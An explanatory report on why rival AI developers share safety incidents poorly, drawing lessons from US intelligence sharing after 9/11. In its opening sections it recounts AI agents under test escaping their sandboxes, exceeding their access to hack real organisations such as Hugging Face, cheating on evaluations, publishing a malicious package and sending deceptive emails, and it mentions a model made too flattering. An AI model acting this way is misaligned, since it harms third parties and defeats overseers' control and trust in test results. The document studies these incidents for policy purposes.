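# Barriers to sharing safety incidents and findings between competing AI developers

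## What AI developers could tell each other, and why it matters

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. While building and testing these models, they learn things their competitors also need to know, such as how a model misbehaved, how it performed on a test of dangerous abilities, or who has been trying to attack it. Some of this knowledge reaches competitors through public reports, shared contractors and a voluntary agreement that six large companies signed in March 2025 through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Much of it arrives late or never leaves the company, partly because of commercial incentives, secrecy, law and distrust. US intelligence agencies faced several of the same obstacles to sharing information before and after the attacks of 11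 September 2001.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case so far dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit flaws in computer systems. The models worked as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got onto it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. The timeline below follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

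| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet against the rules | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity; staff trace it to a test and let the test run on | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and they repair it | OpenAI's responders, and from 6 July JFrog, the maker of the software |
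| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests; agents reach the internet again a day later | No one, until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | OpenAI does not yet suspect its own agents |
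| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

The week from 13 to 20 July is the oddest part of this. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack, and the FBI had heard of it, well before OpenAI noticed anything. The two companies were in touch on 17 July, but about something else. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Once the companies compared their evidence, they made the connection within the day.

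Other developers might have been able to use this information as early as late May, eight weeks before the public notice. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Picking 26 May as the day rivals should have heard would be hindsight, though, because in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know what the agents' messages meant, and a company cannot pass on a warning it has not recognised. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem when it resumed work.

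A fairer date is 5 or 6 July, when responders had proof that agents under test had taken over an internal service. OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog almost at once, following the settled custom in computer security that whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor. The incident also showed that agents in a routine test would attack the infrastructure around them, but there was no vendor to report that to.

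Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, says it checked its own tests because of OpenAI's public notice of 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review that began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, one of its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI's notice (OpenAI, 2026) gave only preliminary findings, but these were enough for Anthropic to find, in about two days of searching, a problem it had missed for three months. If the notice had come on 6 July, Anthropic could presumably have found the incidents two weeks sooner.

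Other uses need much more than the bare fact of an incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at a competitor, Thinking Machines, called within days for a detailed transcript. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that he asked, among other things, whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking and how it rationalised its behaviour. A developer would want such answers before changing how it trains its models. Hugging Face's own technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, could describe the agents only from the victim's side. Evidence about their reasoning came only on 26 August, when OpenAI's report came out together with *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a separate investigation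 by three outside researchers who had spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

### One contractor, four developers

Anthropic's three incidents all involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. The environments had internet access when they should have had none, and models from all four companies broke into real systems as a result. Google's three cases dated from May. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July.

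The public learned of the incidents in stages: Anthropic published on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta followed on 5 August, and Google confirmed its three cases on 18 September. Meta's statement, carried in CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, said its case resembled the earlier ones. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, observes that the events can be read as four companies losing control of four models, which concerns what models can do, or as one misconfigured test environment, which concerns how to manage a supplier. The two readings call for different remedies, and a developer that knew only its own case had little way to tell which was right. Irregular was in a position to see all four developers' cases. The seven weeks between the first and last disclosures matter less for those developers, who had the news by the end of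 July, than for everyone else who runs such tests.

One of the others was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. From 25 to 28 July it ran cybersecurity tests in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, some of it against real people. Willison (2026), a software developer who logs such cases, quotes the institute's account of the worst attempt, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a public software project and sent deceptive emails to its maintainers. On 24 July, the day before these tests began, Anthropic had found that the same model had earlier published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In its post, Anthropic lists Irregular and the three affected organisations as the parties it notified on 27 July.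 It went public on 30 July, after the institute's tests had ended.

A call on the 24th might not have changed anything, since the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose and OpenAI's general warning had by then been public for three days. Still, a specific warning about a specific model is harder to dismiss than news of another company's accident.

### Three kinds of information

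Google had known about its cases since late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt they did not require public disclosure. Its reasons, quoted in Willison's log, were that the model had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real. Whether developers disclose such cases depends largely on what counts as an incident.

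An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or broke a safety or security limit. Google's cases therefore qualify whether or not they caused harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. OpenAI's report contains an early example. On 8 May, an agent in training had a task that it could not finish without internet access, which it did not have. It tried to get round the restriction and failed. A competitor that hears of either kind of event can search its own records for the same behaviour and fix the weakness before a more capable model finds it.

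Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched for OpenAI's agents after other reports of stray activity, and in October it announced that it had found unauthorised edits and some failed attempts to exploit one of its tools. A near miss inside a company's own test environment leaves no such trace elsewhere, so others can learn from it only if the company discloses it.

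An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon. In July 2026 the UK institute found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, in 8 to 14 percent of runs, which it calls a lower bound. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that one common way of cheating was to attack a system other than the intended target. This happened in about half of the cheating runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case. A rival that learned of a result like this could recheck its own scores, since a model that stole the answers has not shown the skill being tested, and could contain its next test more tightly. The institute could compare five models because it had access to all of them, but a developer testing only its own model would not know whether that model's rate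 of cheating was unusual.

Security threats are the remaining kind. A *threat indicator* is a technical sign of an attack or attacker, such as an account pattern or a network address. Much of the current interest concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. People in the field call it adversarial when someone does it at scale against the provider's terms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information in 2026 pointing to such campaigns by Chinese developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a Center for a New American Security list of what US companies could usefully exchange: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hashed prompt is a fingerprint that lets a second company check whether it has received the same query without the first one revealing the text.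 A rival could use this information to look for the same customer under other names and cut it off. Pooling helps because a campaign that spreads its queries over several providers may look unremarkable to each. The benefit fades fast, since an attacker can open new accounts.

### Sharing, reporting and response

All three kinds of information can be shared by different routes, which people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates these routes as follows.

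| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Back and forth among several parties | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Timing | Continuous | After an event, within a set period | Immediate, once someone has identified the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
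| Parties | Developers, researchers, governments | Companies and regulators | The company's own teams, affected parties, outside experts |

Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust, while reporting usually follows from a legal duty and is triggered by a specific event. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials on 20 July, they were doing incident response. A public announcement prompted Anthropic's review. That announcement fits none of these categories well, because it served the purpose of sharing but involved no reciprocity.

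Most near misses will fall below any sensible threshold for mandatory reports, so the Forum would leave them to voluntary channels. It also warns that a company will "rationally limit" what it shares if joining a sharing scheme exposes it to reporting duties. The Forum said it takes no part in mandatory reporting itself, in slides for *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency.

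Its members are the companies that reporting laws would bind, which is a reason to be wary of its preference for narrow triggers. The prediction about behaviour is still plausible, but the Google case counts against it. Google applied its own threshold and kept three break-ins from the public for seven weeks. According to Willison, it confirmed them only after a newspaper asked.

### Why compare AI companies with intelligence agencies

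In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber defence agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, compares the incidents of July 2026 with the warnings that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001. She argues that in both cases the signs were visible but the ability to assemble them was missing. Frontier developers are also in much the same position as the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and their sister agencies, which compete for money and credit, hold secrets they are reluctant to hand over, and each see only part of a shared danger. But the agencies have a long record, which the developers lack. They have been under instructions to share since the attacks, and official reviewers have spent two decades measuring how far they do.

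The differences are large, however:

- The agencies have one government over them, which can order them to share and replace the officials who refuse. OpenAI and Google answer to separate boards.
- A common budget pays for the agencies, so whoever controls it can reward cooperation. Each developer lives on its own revenue and investment, and a rival's gain may be its loss.
- An agency has no customers or shareholders to lose when a mistake comes out. A developer has both, and it can face legal trouble as well: about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the attorney general of Alabama sent the company a subpoena over the incident, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

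The companies have one advantage over an agency with a secret source to protect, which can seldom publish its notices. OpenAI could post its notice on a public website, where every competitor could read it the same day.

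## How US intelligence agencies were made to share after 9/11

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. According to *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, US agencies missed ten opportunities to disrupt the plot. Eight of these involved Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the hijackers on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA, which gathers intelligence abroad, had known about Mihdhar for twenty months. The FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the country, had known for about three weeks that both men might be in the United States.

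### Two men the CIA lost track of

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, came across three men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials correctly suspected that Khalid and Nawaf belonged to an "operational cadre", but the NSA did not try to identify them because it saw its job as supporting agencies such as the CIA and waited for one of them to ask. Its database held enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid's. With that name, the State Department could have found that the two men had obtained US visas in Jeddah on almost the same day.

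In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a valid US visa. It did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. When he and Hazmi flew on to Bangkok, the alert reached officials there too late for anyone to follow them. On 14 January the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the group. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles the next day.

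The CIA had several more chances to pass this on. In March 2000, a cable from Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody at the CIA saw what it meant. In January 2001, a source revealed that a major figure in the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship attacked in Yemen three months earlier, had also been at the Kuala Lumpur meeting. The CIA did not tell the FBI, which was investigating the bombing. In May, a CIA official reviewing the messages found the visa, the flight and the link to the Cole, but he did not tell the FBI either. In June, officials from both agencies met the Cole investigators but still did not give them the full story.

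The FBI learned in late August that both men might be in the country. Its New York office assigned the search to one agent as a routine matter, and a misunderstanding about the legal "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigators kept more experienced colleagues out of it. The FBI's acting director first heard of the search on 11 September.

The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would have prevented the attacks, because al-Qaeda had coped before when its operatives couldn't enter the country. If the FBI had let them in and watched them patiently, it might have learned more. More sharing alone would have addressed about half of the ten missed opportunities. By a rough count, five happened because somebody didn't pass on a known fact. In the other five, an agency had the information but failed to make a plan, see its significance or connect it with something else.

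### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to FBI headquarters and to colleagues in New York about the number of suspicious men training at local flight schools. He thought Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, might be sending students to the United States to study aviation. He proposed that the FBI list the country's flight schools, build contacts with them, check students' visas and discuss the idea with other agencies. Headquarters did none of this before the attacks, and the managers named on the memo did not see it until afterwards.

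Williams worried more about bombs on board planes and did not predict suicide hijackings. Acting on his memo would probably not have exposed the plot, but it might have led officials to take a second report more seriously. In August 2001 the authorities in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school. The CIA director heard about the case, under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", weeks before the FBI's own assistant director for counterterrorism did. OpenAI's early signals in 2026 also stalled inside the organization, between one team and the leaders responsible for detecting incidents.

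Even the CIA director's briefing did not change the warnings the government issued. The 9/11 Commission traced this to the failure of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center to analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. Without that analysis, the center had no list of signs to watch for, and flight training meant little to its analysts. Recipients can easily overlook a shared report if they aren't looking for anything in particular. Anthropic was much better placed in July 2026, because OpenAI's notice gave it a specific behaviour to search for in its own records.

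### What the Commission blamed

*How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reform, blames much of the agencies' failure to share information on incentives. Officials who shared a secret improperly risked criminal, civil or disciplinary penalties, while withholding one carried no risk and sharing brought few rewards. Agencies had also come to feel that they owned the information they gathered, although taxpayers had paid for it. The need-to-know principle, under which a cleared person sees a secret only if the job requires it, made the problem worse because it assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information.

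The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to reward sharing. It proposed that the author of a report separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them, so that as many people as possible could read some version of it. Staff would be able to search other agencies' databases, and the system would log every query. The commission wrote that the technology already existed but the government lacked rules for using it.

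Rules and habits alone do not explain why the agencies withheld information, because the same agencies shared freely in the last weeks of 1999, when al-Qaeda plots were expected around the millennium. Even the FBI, which usually shared almost nothing, passed information on, and some of it reached airport managers and local police who had never seen such material before. No reform had taken place. The 9/11 Commission attributed the sharing to general anxiety about the date and, at least as much, to everyone having the same news. Jordan had arrested 16 plotters, and a US customs agent had caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border, which led the television news for a week. The sharing stopped when the alarm passed. In the summer of 2001 the CIA's director tried to raise a similar alarm, but almost all of his evidence was secret.

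The commissioners also warned that phrases they themselves used, such as "information sharing" and "connecting the dots", were too narrow because "they describe the symptoms, not the disease." In every example they examined, no one was in charge of the case with the power to draw on all the agencies, assign tasks and check that people had done them. When they asked the CIA who had been responsible for managing the hunt for Mihdhar and Hazmi, the head of its operations directorate said everyone involved had been. The director of the al-Qaeda unit said he had not thought it was his job to direct what should be done.

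The same thing had happened on a larger scale in December 1998. The director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA and nominally led the other agencies, wrote in a memo that the agencies were at war with al-Qaeda and should spare no resources. The memo changed very little, although the NSA and the CIA had both received it. The head of the NSA thought it applied only to the CIA, and CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

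Jen Easterly's point was about assembling the signs, but somebody must also be responsible for acting on them. In July 2026, the testing contractor Irregular could see all four developers' cases, but nobody had the job of warning everyone else who ran such tests.

### What Congress built

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, five months after the Commission reported. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence community, a job the head of the CIA had previously done while also running the CIA. The commissioners had wanted the director to sit in the president's office, control the budget and approve the choice of agency heads. Congress instead placed the post outside the president's office and protected the departments' existing powers, so the Pentagon kept much of its control over the agencies it housed, including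 the NSA.

The act also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, which President Bush had set up by executive order that August. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and other departments work there together on intelligence about all terrorism that isn't purely domestic. The centre keeps the government's classified database of known and suspected international terrorists. An FBI-run screening centre draws an unclassified list from it, the "terrorist watchlist" that border officials and police use. The counterterrorism centre can plan joint operations, but the agencies carry them out.

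The act's third creation was the Information Sharing Environment, a framework of policies, common standards and technologies for exchanging terrorism-related information among federal agencies, states, local police, tribes and companies. A programme manager was to run it, with government-wide authority to issue standards, help settle disputes and report to Congress on each agency's progress. The post came close to the Commission's idea of putting somebody in charge, although the manager was in charge of the sharing system, not of any particular case. Analysts also got shared platforms such as Intellipedia and A-Space.

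From 2003, states and large cities set up fusion centres, offices where local police and federal staff exchange and analyse reports of possible threats. There were 80 by 2022. The federal government gives them grants, posts staff to them and assesses them every year, but the states own them, and the Department of Homeland Security has no authority to order them to coordinate with anyone. Fusion centres are a better comparison for frontier developers than the CIA or the NSA because they are separate organisations under separate leaders, and the federal government can influence them only through persuasion, funding or useful help.

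### The auditors' verdict

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, added the sharing of terrorism-related information to its list of high-risk government activities in 2005 and removed it in February 2017. In *High-Risk Series*, his testimony to the Senate as head of GAO, Dodaro (2017) said that the programme manager and the agencies had met all five conditions for removal: committed leadership, sufficient capacity, a plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. None of the other 31 areas on the list had met all five. He added that some risk remained and that the work had to continue.

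This was a judgement about management, and GAO had good grounds for it, because the agencies had completed all nine tasks it set. However, one task required the government either to show how far sharing had improved or only to show that it was developing ways to measure this. The government could therefore leave the list without knowing how much sharing had improved.

Officials had also drawn up a plan in 2013 with 16 priority objectives, and by the end of the 2016 fiscal year they had completed 13. GAO's *Counterterrorism* (2023) describes the three that remained:

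- Agencies were to label their data in a common way, so that a search in one system could find records in another.
- They needed a common method of checking a user's identity and clearance across federal networks.
- They were to agree on automatic rules for deciding who could discover and open a given record.

The three unfinished objectives are central to what the Commission had asked for. An analyst searching for the name "Nawaf" in 1999 would have needed all three to find the NSA's earlier intercepts and the State Department's visa record without asking anyone. The count of 13 out of 16 weights every objective equally, but the unfinished ones were among the hardest and most useful.

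The programme manager's office was already in decline when GAO gave its approval. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) placed it under another official in June 2016 and cut its budget for the following year by 21 percent. ODNI's annual report to Congress for 2017 presented both changes as gains in efficiency. The programme manager resigned in 2017, and the president did not appoint another.

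The agencies continued their pilot projects, but GAO found that nobody had assessed whether these advanced the three objectives. Homeland Security and the FBI had not done so, and the Justice Department said it was ODNI's responsibility. ODNI had divided the manager's functions among its offices, and one office that worked on the objectives said it had not checked its work against the plan since 2017. Amendments passed in 2019 and 2020 had also made the law confusing. They left the president to choose a programme manager and the Director of National Intelligence to appoint one, but barred the president from delegating responsibility for the system to the director. White House officials said this had made the post harder to fill.

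GAO interviewed the directors of six fusion centres and representatives of two boards that advise the FBI's terrorism task forces. Seven of the eight groups said that sharing had improved since 2017. Some centres received the same report through several channels, but they preferred this to not receiving it. GAO acknowledged that eight interviews cannot represent the whole country. The audit was ready in November 2022 but came out in June 2023 because ODNI spent the months in between checking it for sensitive material.

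Little seems to have come of GAO's recommendations. GAO asked Congress to clarify the law and asked the White House to fill the post and have the new manager assess progress. The only dated entry in the follow-up notes to GAO's *Counterterrorism* is from August 2023, when Congress had not acted. The White House did not respond to the request to fill the post and disagreed with the request for an assessment. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40 percent. No one has the power to order AI companies to share, and even over agencies that power is less useful when the people who hold it turn to other priorities.

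### The airliner bombing attempt of December 2009

The new system's most serious test came on 25 December 2009, long before GAO approved it. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight approaching Detroit. The device did not explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Five weeks earlier, his father had told officials at the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had become involved with extremists in Yemen.

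The embassy passed the warning on, and the National Counterterrorism Center entered the son's name in its database. Nobody moved it to the watchlist, because the father's report alone did not meet the standard. Other intelligence pointed to a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and to a Nigerian who might be involved. Analysts at the centre and at the CIA had access to these reports but did not connect them. A misspelling of the son's name also led the State Department to believe at first that he had no valid US visa.

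President Obama's review concluded in January 2010 that the government had mainly failed to connect and understand intelligence it already had, rather than to collect or share it. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure that May. It found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, five years after Congress set up a centre to keep the shared knowledge about them.

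The case is evidence that the reforms had made information move faster between agencies. Beginning in 2000, the CIA kept Mihdhar's visa from the FBI for more than a year, while in 2009 an embassy's warning reached the central database within days. But this was the failure the commissioners had warned about when they said the labels were too narrow. Faster sharing had also given analysts far more to read, which makes a connection easier to miss unless somebody is assigned to look for it.

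### The Senate inquiry into fusion centres

A Senate subcommittee spent two years examining fusion centres and published a 146-page report in October 2012. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), the subcommittee found that the centres had done little to combat terrorism and had threatened civil liberties. Its investigators reviewed more than 600 unclassified reports, written over about a year, and could not identify one that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. Security Magazine mentions a report about the books a Muslim community group recommended and others about citizens who spoke to Muslim groups about parenting.

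Homeland Security replied that the inquiry was outdated and inaccurate, and that it considered only what the centres produced, not what local governments gained from contact with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee also rejected the findings. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that the committee credited fusion centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". As an example, officials often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway.

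Homeland Security's criticism of the subcommittee's method was fair. A police department that receives a useful warning benefits from sharing even if its own reports are worthless, and the subcommittee's sample could not show that. But Homeland Security could not say whether it had spent less than $300 million on the centres or as much as $1.4 billion, so it could not show that the benefits were worth the money. Supporters chose the subway case as an example, and a few such cases cannot show how often the centres made a difference. The inquiry does show that an increase in the number of reports is weak evidence of success, because people who are expected to share will find something to send.

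### Activity and results

A few weeks after GAO took the subject off its list, the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, DHS and DOJ published a less favorable account, *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (2017). They had interviewed more than 450 people at the agencies and their state and local partners. They found real commitment to sharing and made 23 recommendations. The main agreement on who should share what dated from 2003, before the Director of National Intelligence or the National Counterterrorism Center existed. Without a working guide, people relied on personal relationships, which end when somebody changes jobs. The Washington Times reports that 39 percent of the 133 agencies represented on the boards of the FBI's task forces failed to attend at least half the time.

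Some agencies got on better with the FBI than others. Customs and Border Protection, which checks travellers, said it generally got on well with the FBI, and some of its officials thought this was because it had data on travellers that the FBI needed. Investigators at Immigration and Customs Enforcement described a difficult relationship. FBI field offices complained that these investigators were doing the FBI's work, and the investigators heard about the complaints. All three agencies had the same president and the same instructions to share, but the investigators' work overlapped more with the FBI's. Frontier AI developers also overlap a great deal, since they sell similar products to many of the same customers.

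The two verdicts of early 2017 are compatible, because GAO checked whether the government had a working programme and the inspectors general asked how well it worked for people in the field. Neither review measured how much safer the country had become. The figures below come from the two reviews and GAO's *Information Sharing* (2013), an audit with later updates. They are ordered roughly from those that measure only activity to those that come closer to measuring results.

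| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Priority objectives complete by 2017 | 13 of 16 | Policies and standards in place |
| Local officers acting as contacts for fusion centres, 2011 to 2014 | From about 19,700 to 40,187 | People with a role |
| Reports of suspicious activity, 2012 to 2015 | Up 96 percent | Reports filed |
| State and local nominations to the terrorist watchlist, 2015 | 623, of which 79 percent succeeded | Names that a second agency judged worth listing |
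| Police operations entered in three linked warning systems, by October 2015 | More than 159,000, with over 800 matches | Cases in which separate operations might have collided |

The last row comes closest to measuring a result. Police forces register planned raids and undercover operations so that two teams do not run into each other, and each match identifies a danger that either force might have missed alone. These matches are a clear measure because the purpose is narrow. Preventing terrorism is much harder to measure, since nobody can count attacks that did not happen or separate the effect of sharing from that of other measures such as locked cockpit doors. The inspectors general give one persuasive example from Boston in 2015, when information shared between federal and local police was a large part of why they stopped a man who planned to attack officers.

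The costs are just as uncertain. The agencies could not tell the inspectors general how much money and staff time they spent on sharing, and ODNI had stopped reporting the cost separately in 2013 because it considered sharing part of everyday work. GAO found 91 instances of overlapping analysis by different local bodies, and found that agencies did not hold these bodies accountable for coordinating. The agencies later began collecting figures on coordination, but their first joint report, in December 2015, left out the FBI's task forces.

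AI developers could measure some results of sharing more easily than the agencies can. A company that receives a warning can search its test records and count the incidents it finds, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's notice. That count is a better measure of the notice's value than the number of notices sent.

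## What rival AI developers share today

Six frontier developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a private channel for exchanging safety and security information since March 2025. They also read one another's public reports, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anyone can judge the reports and test results, but almost everything outsiders know about the private channel comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which runs it.

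### How the Forum's agreement works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its sharing started small, with briefings about work that members were publishing anyway. For example, it helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent) and when OpenAI published reports on people who misuse its models. Meanwhile, it spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what else they could share. It announced the resulting agreement on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

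The agreement is meant for risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories of information that members can exchange.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, harmful material planted in training data |
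| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, threat indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy |

A company that receives information can use it for only nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. Suppose Microsoft finds a jailbreak that gets chatbots to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and shares it with OpenAI. OpenAI could add the jailbreak to its safety tests, search its records for customers who have tried it, and train its next model on artificial examples so that the model refuses. It could also use the jailbreak in safety research or include it in its plans for handling incidents. It could not use what it learned to make its models better at biology in general or to win over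 Microsoft's customers.

The Frontier Model Forum says it built legal and technical systems that allow candid exchange, protect intellectual property and keep the companies within antitrust law, but it does not describe them in any detail. A member would also probably struggle to find out that a rival had broken the limits on using shared information, since a company can seldom show where an idea in someone else's model came from.

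The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that each piece of information reaches the teams who work on that risk, and it leaves more general AI problems to other channels. Many organisations are outside the agreement. Elon Musk's company xAI is not a member, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public evidence in November 2025 that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. Hugging Face and the testing contractor Irregular are not members either, although both were centrally involved in the incidents of July 2026.

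### Where a model's own misbehaviour fits

None of the three categories explicitly covers a model that misbehaves without anyone attacking it. The examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody trying to get past a model's safeguards, and the threats category includes only threats to models. An agent that breaks out of its test environment might count as a flaw in "intended functionality", but only if a company interprets the category broadly.

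"Capabilities of concern" fits the worst cases better. The agents' takeover of an internal service at OpenAI in early July 2026 was evidence of both autonomy and skill at cyberattacks, so OpenAI could probably have reported it to the other five members. They could have used the report to improve their monitoring, because detecting anomalous behaviour is one of the nine permitted purposes. But because the category is about what models can do, a company may be inclined to report the skill and leave out the behaviour. Anthropic already knew that its models could hack, but it needed to know that an agent might attack real systems during an ordinary test.

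Less dangerous misbehaviour has no obvious place in the Forum's voluntary channel. OpenAI once had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Other developers train their models in similar ways and could have learned from this, but flattery is unlikely to count as a threat to national security. The channel also has no category for near misses, although the Forum recommends leaving them to voluntary channels.

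The four developers whose models broke into real systems in 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had all signed the agreement. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of them used the channel to warn the others, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public notice prompted its own review.

### The first year

In February 2026 the Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts and datasets for testing how models answer them. These prompts are questions about biology or computer security that might come from a student or an attacker. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security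 improvements across member firms", but it gave no example.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also worked together on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks that bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Amazon, the industry had no agreed method before. A common method makes sharing more useful because a company that receives a warning about a "severe" jailbreak can tell what the sender means. In April 2026, Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reported that US developers were also sharing information to detect adversarial distillation.

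The Forum said in February that it would test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and exploring what it could share with governments. In June its executive director described the agreement to Congress and listed the same six members (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In September Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI official, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies, all Forum members, are also planning a standards body, according to The Straits Times (2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

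Outsiders cannot check the Forum's claims about results because it has not published the text of the agreement, the number of exchanges, how long they took or how many led a recipient to change something. Its descriptions mention no penalty for a member that withholds information, and a voluntary agreement may well have none. The Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2025 that "details on implementation and use are unclear". The Forum has since explained the permitted uses, but it has said little about what members do in practice.

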